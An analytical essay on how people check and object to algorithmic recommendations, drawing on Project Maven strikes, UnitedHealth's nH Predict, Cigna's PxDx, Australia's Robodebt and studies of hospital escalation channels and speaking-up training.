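Supporters of military AI argue that people make many of the mistakes that kill civilians, and that software could catch some of them. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) draws on a review of thousands of past incidents to identify how these mistakes happen. In one incident, a pilot matched information about a threat to the wrong place and fired on civilians and friendly forces. A program that compared the pilot's aim with the known positions of friendly troops might have warned him. Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which still have terrible accidents but, he argues, far fewer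 than human drivers.

The argument depends on the software's accuracy. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, cited in Air Force Times, showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures predate later versions and don't measure accuracy in choosing lawful targets.

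In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, warns that errors can also add up when several programs work in sequence. If three programs are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 73% of the time. A person between the steps can lower that risk only by checking each program's output against another source.

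A 2019 strike in Syria shows how a correct detection can lead to harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts how Maven's software spotted a vehicle that human observers had missed near a US raid. The American commander on the ground called in an attack. It killed two men and took off the right arm of a third, a farm worker called Barakat who was on his way home with friends. The US military rejected his claim of harm and did not publish the results of a second review.

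Maven correctly detected a vehicle. The commander had to judge separately whether its occupants were a threat, during a raid and with most of the surveillance aimed elsewhere. In this case the software gave him an additional target but, as far as anyone has reported, no better way to tell who was inside. It could also have detected real attackers whom everyone else had missed.

In an analysis that the monitoring group Airwars published with The Intercept, Shabibi looks for a wider pattern in Somalia, where Maven's software arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures for the two years on either side of that date, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

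| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because the number of strikes more than doubled. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. If the last row means roughly 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153, the difference could easily be due to chance.

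In 2017, shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule that had required near certainty about the effects of a strike. This change alone could explain much of the increase.

According to Lawfare, the special operations troops who received Maven's first software in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it. If it stayed disconnected for much of the two years, we can learn almost nothing about AI from the comparison. The case would instead be an example of implementers rejecting a whole system because it did not work, which may have been the right decision. Nobody outside the military can check whether it did stay disconnected, because the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used Maven.

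Even the military may not always know whether AI was used in a strike. In February 2024 Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped identify targets for air strikes in Iraq. Airwars reports that the Pentagon later admitted one civilian death in those strikes, and identified the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When The Independent and Airwars investigated the use of AI in the strikes, Central Command said it "did not know", according to *‘We want to use it for everything’* (The Independent, 2026).

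The Somali figures therefore support Shabibi's conclusion that there is no evidence that AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia, though they do not show that AI increased it. They count against claims that the benefit is already proven.

A more accurate system could still cause more total harm. If AI halved the civilian deaths per strike but let a military carry out three times as many strikes, 50% more civilians would die. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war. Some of the additional strikes may prevent attacks or shorten a war, so a higher death toll would not settle whether the system was worth having. But a commander who hears only that strikes have become more precise can't tell whether total civilian deaths have risen or fallen.

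### How far anonymous sources and single cases go

Xinhua, The New Arab and Reed (2026), in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*, all relay the same CNN report on the database warnings, which cites three people. Bloomberg's account of the cuts and of Maven's part likewise reached most readers through other outlets. Counting articles therefore exaggerates how many people have independently confirmed these accounts.

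Anonymous officials can be well informed and still have reasons to shift blame. Someone who helped introduce Maven might prefer to blame an old database, an analyst might blame the commanders, and a commander might blame the software. Palantir also has a reason to avoid blame, because it wants to keep its customers. Sources are more credible when they admit something against their own interest, as the officer who described his 20-second approvals did.

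Physical evidence supports other parts of the Minab account. Satellite images show the school's fence, entrances and sports field, and weapons experts matched missile fragments to an American cruise missile. Outsiders can therefore be confident that the school was recognisable and that an American missile hit it. The evidence that commanders saw a warning and ignored it is weaker. Claims about what staff expected of Maven have the weakest support, because they concern the private beliefs of unnamed people.

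If CNN's sources are right, the Minab strike shows that a warning can fail when commanders are free to ignore it. How often this happens is unknown, because no outsider has checked the full list of 13,000 targets. The rate would be below 0.01% if the school were the only case, but journalists have reported damage to other civilian sites.

The refusals are even harder to count. Before 28 February, reviewers may have removed dozens of schools and clinics from the list, or none. They may also have rejected real missile sites from which Iran later fired on people. A military could find out by recording every rejected target, the reason, and what later images showed. It could then let an independent reviewer with security clearance publish the totals.

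## Case reports from insurers and welfare agencies

Lawsuits, leaked documents and a public inquiry have made some decisions at insurers and welfare agencies easier to follow than military ones. The American insurer UnitedHealth uses a program called nH Predict for patients who need care after a hospital stay. Its competitor Cigna checks certain bills with a program called PxDx. The Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to reclaim welfare payments.

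Only nH Predict is a predictive model. PxDx compares billing codes with a list, and Robodebt spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. This makes little difference to the person who carries out the result, who still has to notice a mistake, judge how serious it is, be able to stop, and find someone who will act on her objection. Simple rules also make it easier to tell which of these steps failed. Staff could understand exactly what was wrong with Robodebt, so a lack of explanation can't be why their objections failed.

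### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing her with about six million earlier patients. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built it and has also worked for other insurers. Ross and Herman, reporters for the health news outlet STAT, describe a nursing home patient called Walter, whose predicted stay was 16.6 days. Two days before her insurer stopped paying, a naviHealth medical director cited this figure in arguing that she had recovered enough to lose her coverage.

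A predicted length of stay is weak evidence that a patient can manage at home. The physician Ziad Obermeyer, quoted in the AI Incident Database, points out that some people leave nursing homes because they can't pay or have poor insurance. A model trained on their stays could predict the length of the next patient's stay perfectly and still recommend sending that patient home too early.

In 2022 naviHealth told its case managers to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the predicted days, and in 2023 it narrowed this to 1%, according to internal documents that STAT obtained and Ars Technica summarised. For a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 3% is about twelve hours and 1% is about four. Case managers who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. One said the company fired her for missing it and for falling behind on paperwork.

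The Online Journalism Awards' description of STAT's series calls the 1% an overall target, which would let short stays balance long ones. That makes it easy for a large company to meet and hard for one employee. Suppose the predictions are right on average, but the time a patient needs typically differs from the prediction by about five days (the standard deviation). Across 20,000 patients, the differences nearly cancel out. If a case manager let each of her 20 patients stay exactly as long as necessary, her overall result would be within 1% of the prediction only about one time in eight. Even if the company penalised only overruns, she would miss the target about 44% of the time.

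Like the sanction in the theory of justified refusal, such a target raises the amount of doubt an employee needs before she deviates. It also makes the software look more accurate than it is, because if case managers end stays on the predicted day, the records will match the predictions.

Some employees did object through an internal channel, but the people with authority overruled them. STAT (2023) reports that in 2021 staff raised alarms that higher levels of the organisation were rejecting their requests to pay for longer stays. Several of the patients still needed daily infusions for infections. One employee wrote that they had raised such a case twice and the company had still denied it. We don't know how many requests for longer stays managers accepted, or how many of the rejected requests were justified. Staff who see patients every day may also ask for more time than some patients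 need.

In KFF Health News's *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, a naviHealth spokesperson says that the predictions "are estimates only" and that the company does not use the algorithm to make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth likewise calls the tool "a guide" in InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*. This may accurately describe the formal procedure, in which a physician decides, but the estimate is more than a guide to an employee who can lose her job over it.

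### The lawsuit

The former insurance executive Wendell Potter follows a lawsuit against UnitedHealth in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026). Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and others sued in November 2023. Their *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used AI to make coverage decisions that ignored patients' medical needs.

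The "90% error rate" often quoted for nH Predict comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but also that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The true error rate could be anywhere from 0.2%, if all the denials that weren't appealed were right, to nearly 100%, if they were all wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the rate among all denials is likely to be below 90%, but nobody can say by how much.

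Potter also gives figures for all Medicare Advantage plans, the type of private plan for older Americans involved in this dispute. In 2023, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of 3.2 million denied requests for advance approval, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. Appeals therefore overturned roughly one in ten denials, and the denials that nobody appealed may include other mistakes.

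In 2025 the court dismissed several claims but allowed those based on the terms of the insurance contract, according to Midpage's summary of *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). In March 2026 a judge ordered the company to hand over records on whether it had designed the tool to override doctors' judgement, according to Law360's page on *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In September, in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group again denied nearly all the allegations and noted that the court had not allowed the plaintiffs to sue on behalf of a wider class. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their expert witnesses. By that autumn no court had decided whether the software or the physicians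 had made the decisions.

### Cigna and PxDx

Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") software checks whether a patient's diagnosis is on the list for the test their doctor billed. If it is, the software pays the claim. Otherwise, it proposes a denial, which one of Cigna's medical directors signs. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, obtained documents showing that these physicians denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials at a time took 10 seconds.

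The physicians signed without opening the patients' files, so unlike naviHealth's case managers, they had no way to notice a wrong denial. More time would have helped only if they had used it to look at the records. Each month they received a scorecard of how many cases they had cleared. One of them, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in the two months.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours. Spending four minutes on each would take 20,000 hours, which is two months of full-time work for more than 60 physicians. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed the system, said that individual review would be inefficient. He has a point, because most of these tests cost a few hundred dollars and a proper review can cost as much. But Cigna could have paid such claims, as it had done before, or denied them openly by computer. A signature from someone who has not seen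 the file does not protect the patient, and it gives her the false impression that a physician considered her case.

A former Cigna executive told ProPublica that before the system began, his team thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone" and asked the legal department, which approved it. That approval addressed only whether the process was lawful. When Cigna later considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. In another document, it estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, the nerve test would lead to only about 890 appeals a year that could reveal mistakes.

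Cigna rejects much of this account. It says that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that the software approves and pays 94% of the claims automatically, and that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. The review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and Cigna says most patients pay nothing extra. It also says that the savings go to its clients and that medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. The 94% figure is evidence against the charge that the system exists only to deny claims, but it reveals little about the physicians' work, because they sign the claims the software has not paid.

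ProPublica's main example was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no documented deficiency, even though the test was meant to check for one. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* considers this a poor example, although its author has little doubt that Cigna and other insurers deny claims they should pay.

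In court, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Cigna's insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) held that Cigna could not meet this promise by letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". This reasoning did not depend on how advanced the software was. In ruling on the motion, the judge assumed that the plaintiffs' account was true, so the order does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. He also found that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs.

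### A Cigna doctor who objected

*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) shows how a speed target affects someone who checks recommendations, although nurses rather than software made them in this case. Debby Day, another medical director at Cigna, could open the medical records, and she found serious errors in the denials that nurses had prepared. One nurse had recommended refusing a patient's neck scan when the injury was to the hip. Another had entered a mother's name in place of her newborn's, which would have led Cigna to deny the baby an epilepsy evaluation.

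Cigna allotted about four minutes to a request for advance approval. The reporters worked out a formula that reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors on Cigna's monthly dashboard:

score = (number of cases × minutes allotted per case) / minutes worked.

In an eight-hour day of four-minute cases, a doctor must make 120 decisions to score 100% and 84 to score 70%, the level Cigna demanded of Day. At 70%, she has less than six minutes per case. If one difficult file takes an hour, she has about five minutes for each of the others. Wrong decisions count as much toward the score as right ones.

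Day asked her managers how they measured quality and how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions. She said nobody would tell her. In October 2020 Cigna put her on an improvement plan and warned that it might fire her. She appealed to human resources, which replied that her supervisor had metrics "that he must hold everyone to". She retired in 2022.

Cigna calls Day a disgruntled former employee. It says she used the proper ethics channels and the company found no wrongdoing. It also argues that pressure for speed would favour approvals, because a denial takes more work. Day and another former doctor said a denial took less work, because the nurses had already written the text and a doctor only had to paste it in. Emails and a recorded call support Day's account of the pressure, but there is no independent count of how many of her decisions were right.

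### Robodebt

Australia pays many welfare benefits by the fortnight and reduces them according to what the recipient earns in that fortnight. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the earnings recipients had reported with annual records from the tax office. If the two differed, the department asked the recipient to explain the difference, which sometimes involved work done years earlier. When someone did not reply or could not find old payslips, the software often spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the result.

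A simplified example with invented rates shows the mistake. A student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims no benefits. She then loses her job and correctly receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits for the other 13. The software averages her annual earnings of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight. Benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, so the software calculates that she should have received only A$50 a fortnight. It bills her for 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

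A mismatch between the two records justified asking questions, since some people had under-reported their income, but it did not prove that they owed a debt. In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with the power to compel testimony, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its report. According to the Federal Court, the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

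The inquiry found that several people had recognised the problem years before the scheme ended:

| Who raised the concern | Channel | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Government lawyers, 2014 | Advice within the Department of Social Services that averaging did not fit the law | The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and indicated that no new law was necessary |
| Colleen Taylor, compliance officer, 2017 | Letter to the head of the Department of Human Services | Senior officials responded to her, but averaging continued |
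| Terry Carney, tribunal member, 2017 | Rulings that averaging alone did not prove a debt | The department did not appeal, and kept using the method on other people |
| Outside law firm, 2018 | Draft advice that the method was unlawful | The Department of Social Services never had the draft finalised |

Taylor had worked under the earlier system, in which officers checked earnings with employers, so she knew what the new one left out. She gave a specific reason to someone with the power to act, which is what contestability requires of an implementer. Carney's rulings had more force because the department had to obey them, but each one cancelled only one person's debt. The people who received these warnings could keep the scheme running without answering them.

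The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts in November 2019, after a court challenge led it to seek advice from its most senior legal adviser. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials, including two former department heads, had breached the public service's code of conduct. In 2025 the government agreed to pay the victims another A$475 million in compensation. The people who had objected could not use these consequences as a threat, because they came years too late.

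### What the implementers had to work with

| Implementer | Information | Time | Cost of refusing | Response to objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| naviHealth case manager | Patient's condition and predicted stay | Length of the stay | Discipline or dismissal for missing the target | Higher levels overruled staff |
| Doctor using PxDx | Codes, but no patient file | 1.2 seconds on average | A lower count on the monthly scorecard | The legal department had approved the process |
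| Debby Day | Full medical records | About four minutes allotted | Low score and threat of dismissal | Human resources defended the metrics |
| Robodebt compliance officer | Tax data, and payslips if someone obtained them | Often no officer reviewed the debt | Unclear, but one refusal would not have stopped the scheme | Officials replied without changing the method |

Day corrected individual files, but her challenge to the target that discouraged such corrections failed. An employer can tolerate many individual overrides and still ignore the objection that would prevent the most harm. In the PxDx case, by contrast, the physicians lacked the information to object to any particular denial, so a channel for escalating objections would have achieved little alone.

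All of these cases became public because patients or staff complained. Cases where managers listened and changed a rule would be much harder to find.

### The case for consistency

Insurers and governments have good reasons to limit discretion. Two patients with the same injury should not get different care because one has a more generous reviewer or a more persuasive family. The judges and hiring managers described earlier often made decisions worse when they overrode an algorithm. Day herself found that some doctors were prescribing an expensive immune treatment to patients who did not need it, so she wrote a rule for when Cigna should pay, which she said saved the company millions of dollars.

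A rule applied consistently can still be unfair if it ignores relevant facts. Robodebt applied the same formula to everyone, which did little harm to people with steady wages but produced false debts for people with irregular work.

A rule's errors are also concentrated in particular groups. Suppose that reviewers using their own judgement would wrongly deny 3,000 of 100,000 claims, scattered among all kinds of patients, while a rule would wrongly deny 1,000, all from patients with the same rare condition. The rule does less harm, but unless someone corrects it, patients with that condition will keep having their claims wrongly denied. If a reviewer can report the pattern and someone corrects the rule, that one change prevents most of the 1,000 errors, which is impossible when errors are scattered. Escalation is therefore more useful in an organisation that relies on rules than in one that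 leaves each decision to its staff.

An insurer can also keep decisions consistent without penalizing staff who deviate from a prediction. It could ask reviewers to tie every refusal to a coverage criterion, have a second person decide disputed cases, and judge staff by a random sample of files. The sample should include payments as well as denials, so that a reviewer who approves needless care also gets a poor result. Examining 200 files for half an hour each would take 100 hours, about as long as Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on 300,000 denials.

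## Surveys, trials and rules on raising an objection

Lawsuits and inquiries identify a few employees whose objections failed. Surveys and interviews also reach people who followed a recommendation they doubted or who could not find anyone to object to.

### What nurses, doctors and caseworkers report

In early 2024 National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the US, surveyed more than 2,300 nurses. Among nurses whose employers used software to predict complications, outcomes or readiness for discharge, 40% said they could not change a score to reflect their own judgement. Among those whose employers used devices to assess pain or wounds from images and sound, 29% said they could not change the result. Half of respondents worked for employers that used algorithms to estimate how much nursing each patient would need, and 69% of these nurses said the estimates did not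 match their own assessments.

The survey does not show who was right when a nurse and the software disagreed. A nurse who cannot change a score may still be free to ignore it, unless the hospital uses the score to decide how many nurses work the next shift. The union was campaigning for a pause on AI in hospitals, and nurses who shared its worries may have been more likely to respond.

In another survey, *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* (2026), 60% of nurses with some exposure to AI at work said their employer had not trained them adequately. Wells and Park (2026) write in *AI Comes for Nursing*, an AI Now Institute report that draws on focus groups, that hospitals often give nurses no guidance about who is responsible when a tool makes an error. They cite the union's survey and a magazine article for this claim, so it is not fully independent evidence.

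Health professionals interviewed about AI sometimes mention legal risk. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* (2025), 3 of 20 interviewees worried about the legal consequences of not following a recommendation. Two others thought the software could help them in a dispute by documenting why they had chosen a treatment. In interviews about AI in psychiatry for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025), one physician asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" Another expected the psychiatrist to take the blame for trusting the machine if a patient died by suicide.

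*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Anna Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with and observations of child abuse hotline workers who used a model's risk score. Their use of the score depended partly on what they knew about a family that was missing from the model's data, and partly on organisational pressures and incentives.

Lack of time is another obstacle. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026), Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, said that roughly half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy requires staff to check every one, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. His employer replied that it tests and monitors its tools rigorously and that care teams make the decisions.

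### Not knowing whom to tell

At a large hospital in New Jersey, a cardiologist prescribed dofetilide, a heart drug, to a patient whose heart tracing showed that it was dangerous. Nurses and pharmacists recognised the danger and objected emphatically, but the cardiologist insisted. The patient received the drug and developed a life-threatening heart rhythm. The hospital reviewed the case and concluded that the root cause was that nurses had no precise way to escalate their concern in real time.

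The hospital then drew up a list of people whom staff could call, in order, with their telephone numbers. In *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway*, Sur, Besa and colleagues (2025) surveyed the nursing staff about the list, starting about a year after it was introduced. Of 128 respondents, 89 had at some time worried that a doctor or other provider might harm a patient. Of these, 48 had hesitated to act because they did not know whom to contact other than the provider and their own supervisor. Staff with more than eight years at the hospital reported the same uncertainty.

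Only about 9% of the staff answered, and those who had struggled with such a situation may have been more willing to respond. The question also covered events before the list existed. Still, 48 nursing staff had held back a safety concern because they lacked a telephone number, a problem the hospital can fix cheaply.

About a quarter of respondents had used the new list of people to call, and 88% said they would feel comfortable using it. But more than a third had never heard of it, and 47% were unsure how to use it. The copies at nursing stations left out the telephone numbers, which only supervisors carried. The researchers did not measure how often calls to the people on the list stopped a harmful treatment or delayed a sound one.

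Two respondents mentioned possible retaliation. One of them had recently voiced a concern without suffering for it, and trusted the doctor more as a result. Retaliation is hard to count because the two sides usually disagree about whether it happened. The Next Web's *Medical AI was meant to help* (2026) describes a lawsuit by Traci Tamiko Eto, who joined the Mayo Clinic in 2023 to help build safeguards for its AI. She alleges that the clinic demoted and then fired her for warning about an AI assistant whose error rate at one point reached 67%. Mayo says it is committed to responsible AI.

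### A refusal that a physician overheard

Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, faced nearly the same situation as the nurse with the asthma patient. According to Scientific American, the hospital's AI system raised a sepsis alert for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the hospital's protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, which meant her kidneys were failing, and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused.

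A physician overheard the argument and instead ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. This supports Hart's judgement, although nobody can know what the fluids would have done, and the hospital would not comment. Hart had information the alert did not reflect, could judge it, and was willing to defy a superior. But his objection reached someone with the authority to change the treatment only because the physician happened to overhear it.

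### Training people to speak up

Hospitals have mostly tried to solve the problem by teaching staff how to object. *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016) reports a randomised experiment with 71 practising anaesthetists in Boston. Half attended a 50-minute speaking-up workshop before a simulated operation, and half attended it afterwards. During the simulation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each gave them a reason to object.

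The workshop had no statistically significant effect on whether people spoke up in any of the three situations. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. If half of untrained people would speak up, for example, a 20-percentage-point improvement would fail to reach significance more than half the time.

Participants most often named uncertainty about the problem as an obstacle, along with stereotypes about others on the team, familiarity with the person being challenged, respect for that person's experience, and fear of repercussions. They said familiarity could also help, as could a second opinion and a set form of words. The same factors make Rank and Jacobson's experiment hard to interpret, because the nurses knew the physician and could also consult colleagues.

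Longer courses may do better. In *Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up*, Chen, Wu and Kang (2023) combined 11 studies and found that training significantly improved speaking up, but not nurses' attitudes or confidence. Adequate time and a mix of teaching methods were important. Sur and colleagues, however, cite several reviews that found no consistent benefit from communication training. One possible reason, according to a review by Jones (2021), is that existing relationships and workplace hierarchies can stop such programmes from working in practice.

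Changes to the working routine can also make speaking up feel easier. *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up* (2026) describes a before-and-after study of surgical teams that added a structured briefing during operations. Scrub technicians, anaesthesia staff and the nurses and assistants who circulate in the room rated speaking up as easier than before. Residents (doctors in training) did not, but their ratings were already high. Anaesthesia staff and circulating staff found it harder during difficult operations, which is when an objection may matter most.

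All these studies measured what people said or felt. None showed that fewer patients came to harm, or how many of the additional objections were mistaken.

Ken Hillman and colleagues (2005), in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*, randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals to introduce an emergency team or continue as before. Ward staff could call the team when a patient met certain warning criteria or when they were simply worried. Hospitals with the new system had 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care was 5.3 per 1,000 admissions with the system and 5.9 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

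Staff in that trial were asking for help with a deteriorating patient, not contradicting a superior or a machine, and they often failed to call even when a patient met the criteria. The trial still gives reason not to count calls as successes. In England, National Health Service staff can bring concerns to "Freedom to Speak Up" guardians. Patient Safety Learning reports 18,113 cases between April and September 2025, almost the same number as in those months of 2024. A steady number could mean that staff trust the guardians, that the same problems keep recurring, or both.

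### Challenge rules, stopping work and second readers

Training leaves individuals to decide how far to press an objection, but some workplaces have a rule for this. KevinMD (2013), a medical blog, quotes the US Army's two-challenge rule for aircraft crews. If the pilot at the controls lets the aircraft get into an unsafe position, the other pilot asks whether he is aware of it. If he does not acknowledge the question, the other pilot asks again. If he acknowledges neither question, the other pilot takes the controls.

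This rule deals with a pilot who is confused or absorbed in something else. A pilot who answers both questions but is wrong keeps control, and so would the cardiologist who insisted on dofetilide. The hospital version, in the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Tool: Two-Challenge Rule*, goes further by having the challenger turn to a supervisor and, if necessary, continue up the chain of command. But a nurse does not take over the treatment as the second pilot takes over the aircraft, so the rule depends on a supervisor being available.

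AHRQ also recommends that any team member who discovers an essential safety breach be able to "stop the line", a phrase from car manufacturing. In Toyota's factories, a worker who notices a defect pulls a cord to summon a team leader. The line stops only if they cannot fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that station. Most doubts therefore lead only to a short conversation, and workers do not have to be certain before they pull the cord.

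The Toyota arrangement suits decisions that can wait. The claims reviewer's insurer can go on paying for a patient's stay while someone reads the physiotherapist's note. On a ward, stopping may also do harm, because a patient who really has sepsis would go without treatment.

In another arrangement, two people judge every case separately, so nobody has to start an argument. Many breast-screening programmes do this. Paul Taylor and Henry Potts (2008) systematically reviewed studies of second reading in mammography and found that two readers, with an arbiter for their disagreements, detected more cancers than a single reader and recalled fewer healthy women. Evidence that an arrangement reduces both missed cases and false alarms is unusual.

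The second benefit requires the arbiter. If either reader could recall a woman without the other's agreement, two readers would never recall fewer women than either would alone. The arrangement is expensive, and it works only if the second reader does not copy the first.

### The parts of a working channel

These cases suggest five things that a channel for objections needs. None of these trials tested a channel that had all of them.

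| Part | What it provides | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Named recipient | A person on duty with authority over the decision | Staff hesitate, as 48 did in New Jersey, or depend on being overheard |
| Power to pause | Time to check before the harm occurs | The patient receives the drug while staff are still objecting |
| Deadline for an answer | An end to the pause and a decision someone must make | Officials can leave an objection unresolved, as they did with Robodebt |
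| Record linked to the system | A correction that reaches the next user | A correction is lost, like the analyst's note about the school in Minab |
| Feedback to the objector | A chance to learn which doubts were right | Staff stop objecting, or keep making the same mistaken objections |

The deadline needs a rule for what happens if nobody answers in time. Suppose the claims reviewer sends the 65 flagged files to a supervisor, who never replies. Sixteen of the recommendations are harmful, and carrying out a harmful one does nine times as much damage as a mistaken refusal. If a mistaken refusal does damage B, carrying out all 65 would do 144B of damage, while refusing them all would do 49B. When the supervisor doesn't reply by the deadline, the reviewer should therefore refuse the recommendations, so that the patients stay.

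If she instead went by her own vague impressions and objected to 310 files, again including 16 harmful ones, the opposite rule would be better. Carrying out the recommendations would still lead to a loss of 144B, but refusing them would lead to a loss of 294B. A manager therefore has to know how often objections are justified before choosing the rule, and can find out only by keeping records of how past objections turned out.

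Objections can also overwhelm the person who receives them. A supervisor with 310 objections may start to dismiss them unread, as physicians do with drug warnings. Feedback can reduce the number by teaching staff which doubts to pursue, but staff will take it as a reprimand if they hear only about their mistaken objections.

Employees can also object to a tool as a whole. Scientific American reports that before UC Davis Health in California introduced the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked vital signs, Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, used a right in the union's contract to request a formal discussion about it. She felt that management saw nurses with questions as resistant to technology. Once the device was in use, she found its alerts vague. The hospital dropped it after about a year, saying its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. The nurses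 may have influenced the hospital's decision, but it did not mention them in its explanation.

### Who has to give reasons

Most software that records overrides prompts people for a reason only when they reject a recommendation. If writing a reason takes the claims reviewer ten minutes, rejecting the 65 flagged recommendations in 1,000 files takes her almost eleven hours longer than accepting them.

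The insurer could instead require a reason for each flagged file whichever way she decides. She would write the same 65 explanations but could not avoid any by complying. A random sample of the other 935 files would also show whether she was reading them. The insurer would then be seeking evidence about mistaken overrides and overreliance equally.

Blame can tilt the decision in the same way as paperwork. Write L for the personal cost to the implementer of being blamed for a harmful recommendation that she followed, and M for the cost of being blamed for refusing a sound one. If she cares about the actual harm as well, she should refuse when

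p > (B + M) / (B + M + H + L).

Blaming a reviewer equally for following a harmful recommendation and for refusing a sound one can make her more likely to comply. When H is 9B and she faces no blame, she refuses if the chance of harm is above 10%. If each mistake also brings her blame worth 5B, that threshold rises to 30%, so she follows the flagged recommendations, which are harmful about 25% of the time. Blame would leave the threshold at 10% only if it were proportional to the damage each mistake does, which means nine times as heavy for following a harmful recommendation as for refusing a sound one.

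### How jurors judge doctors who follow or reject AI

In the US, juries decide some medical malpractice cases, and doctors' fear of juries may influence many more decisions. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked a representative sample of 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient. Each participant read one of four versions, in which an AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care and the doctor either accepted or rejected its advice.

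Participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the AI's recommendation of standard care than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended nonstandard care, neither accepting nor rejecting the advice gave the doctor similar protection. The first result probably partly reflects a preference for standard care, since a doctor who rejected standard advice also departed from normal practice.

A doctor who fears a lawsuit therefore finds it hardest to refuse a recommendation that is usually right but wrong for this patient, such as fluids for suspected sepsis. If Hart's patient had died after he withheld fluids, a lawyer could have cited both the alert and the protocol. The experiment's participants were judging a physician, however, and might judge a nurse differently.

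2 Minute Medicine (2025) summarises a later experiment in which mock jurors considered a radiologist being sued over a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, 72.9% sided with the patient if an AI had disagreed with the radiologist, compared with 50.0% if it had agreed. In the lung-cancer case, the figures were 78.7% and 65.2%. The radiologist's position was clearly worse when the AI disagreed with her, and its agreement protected her only partly.

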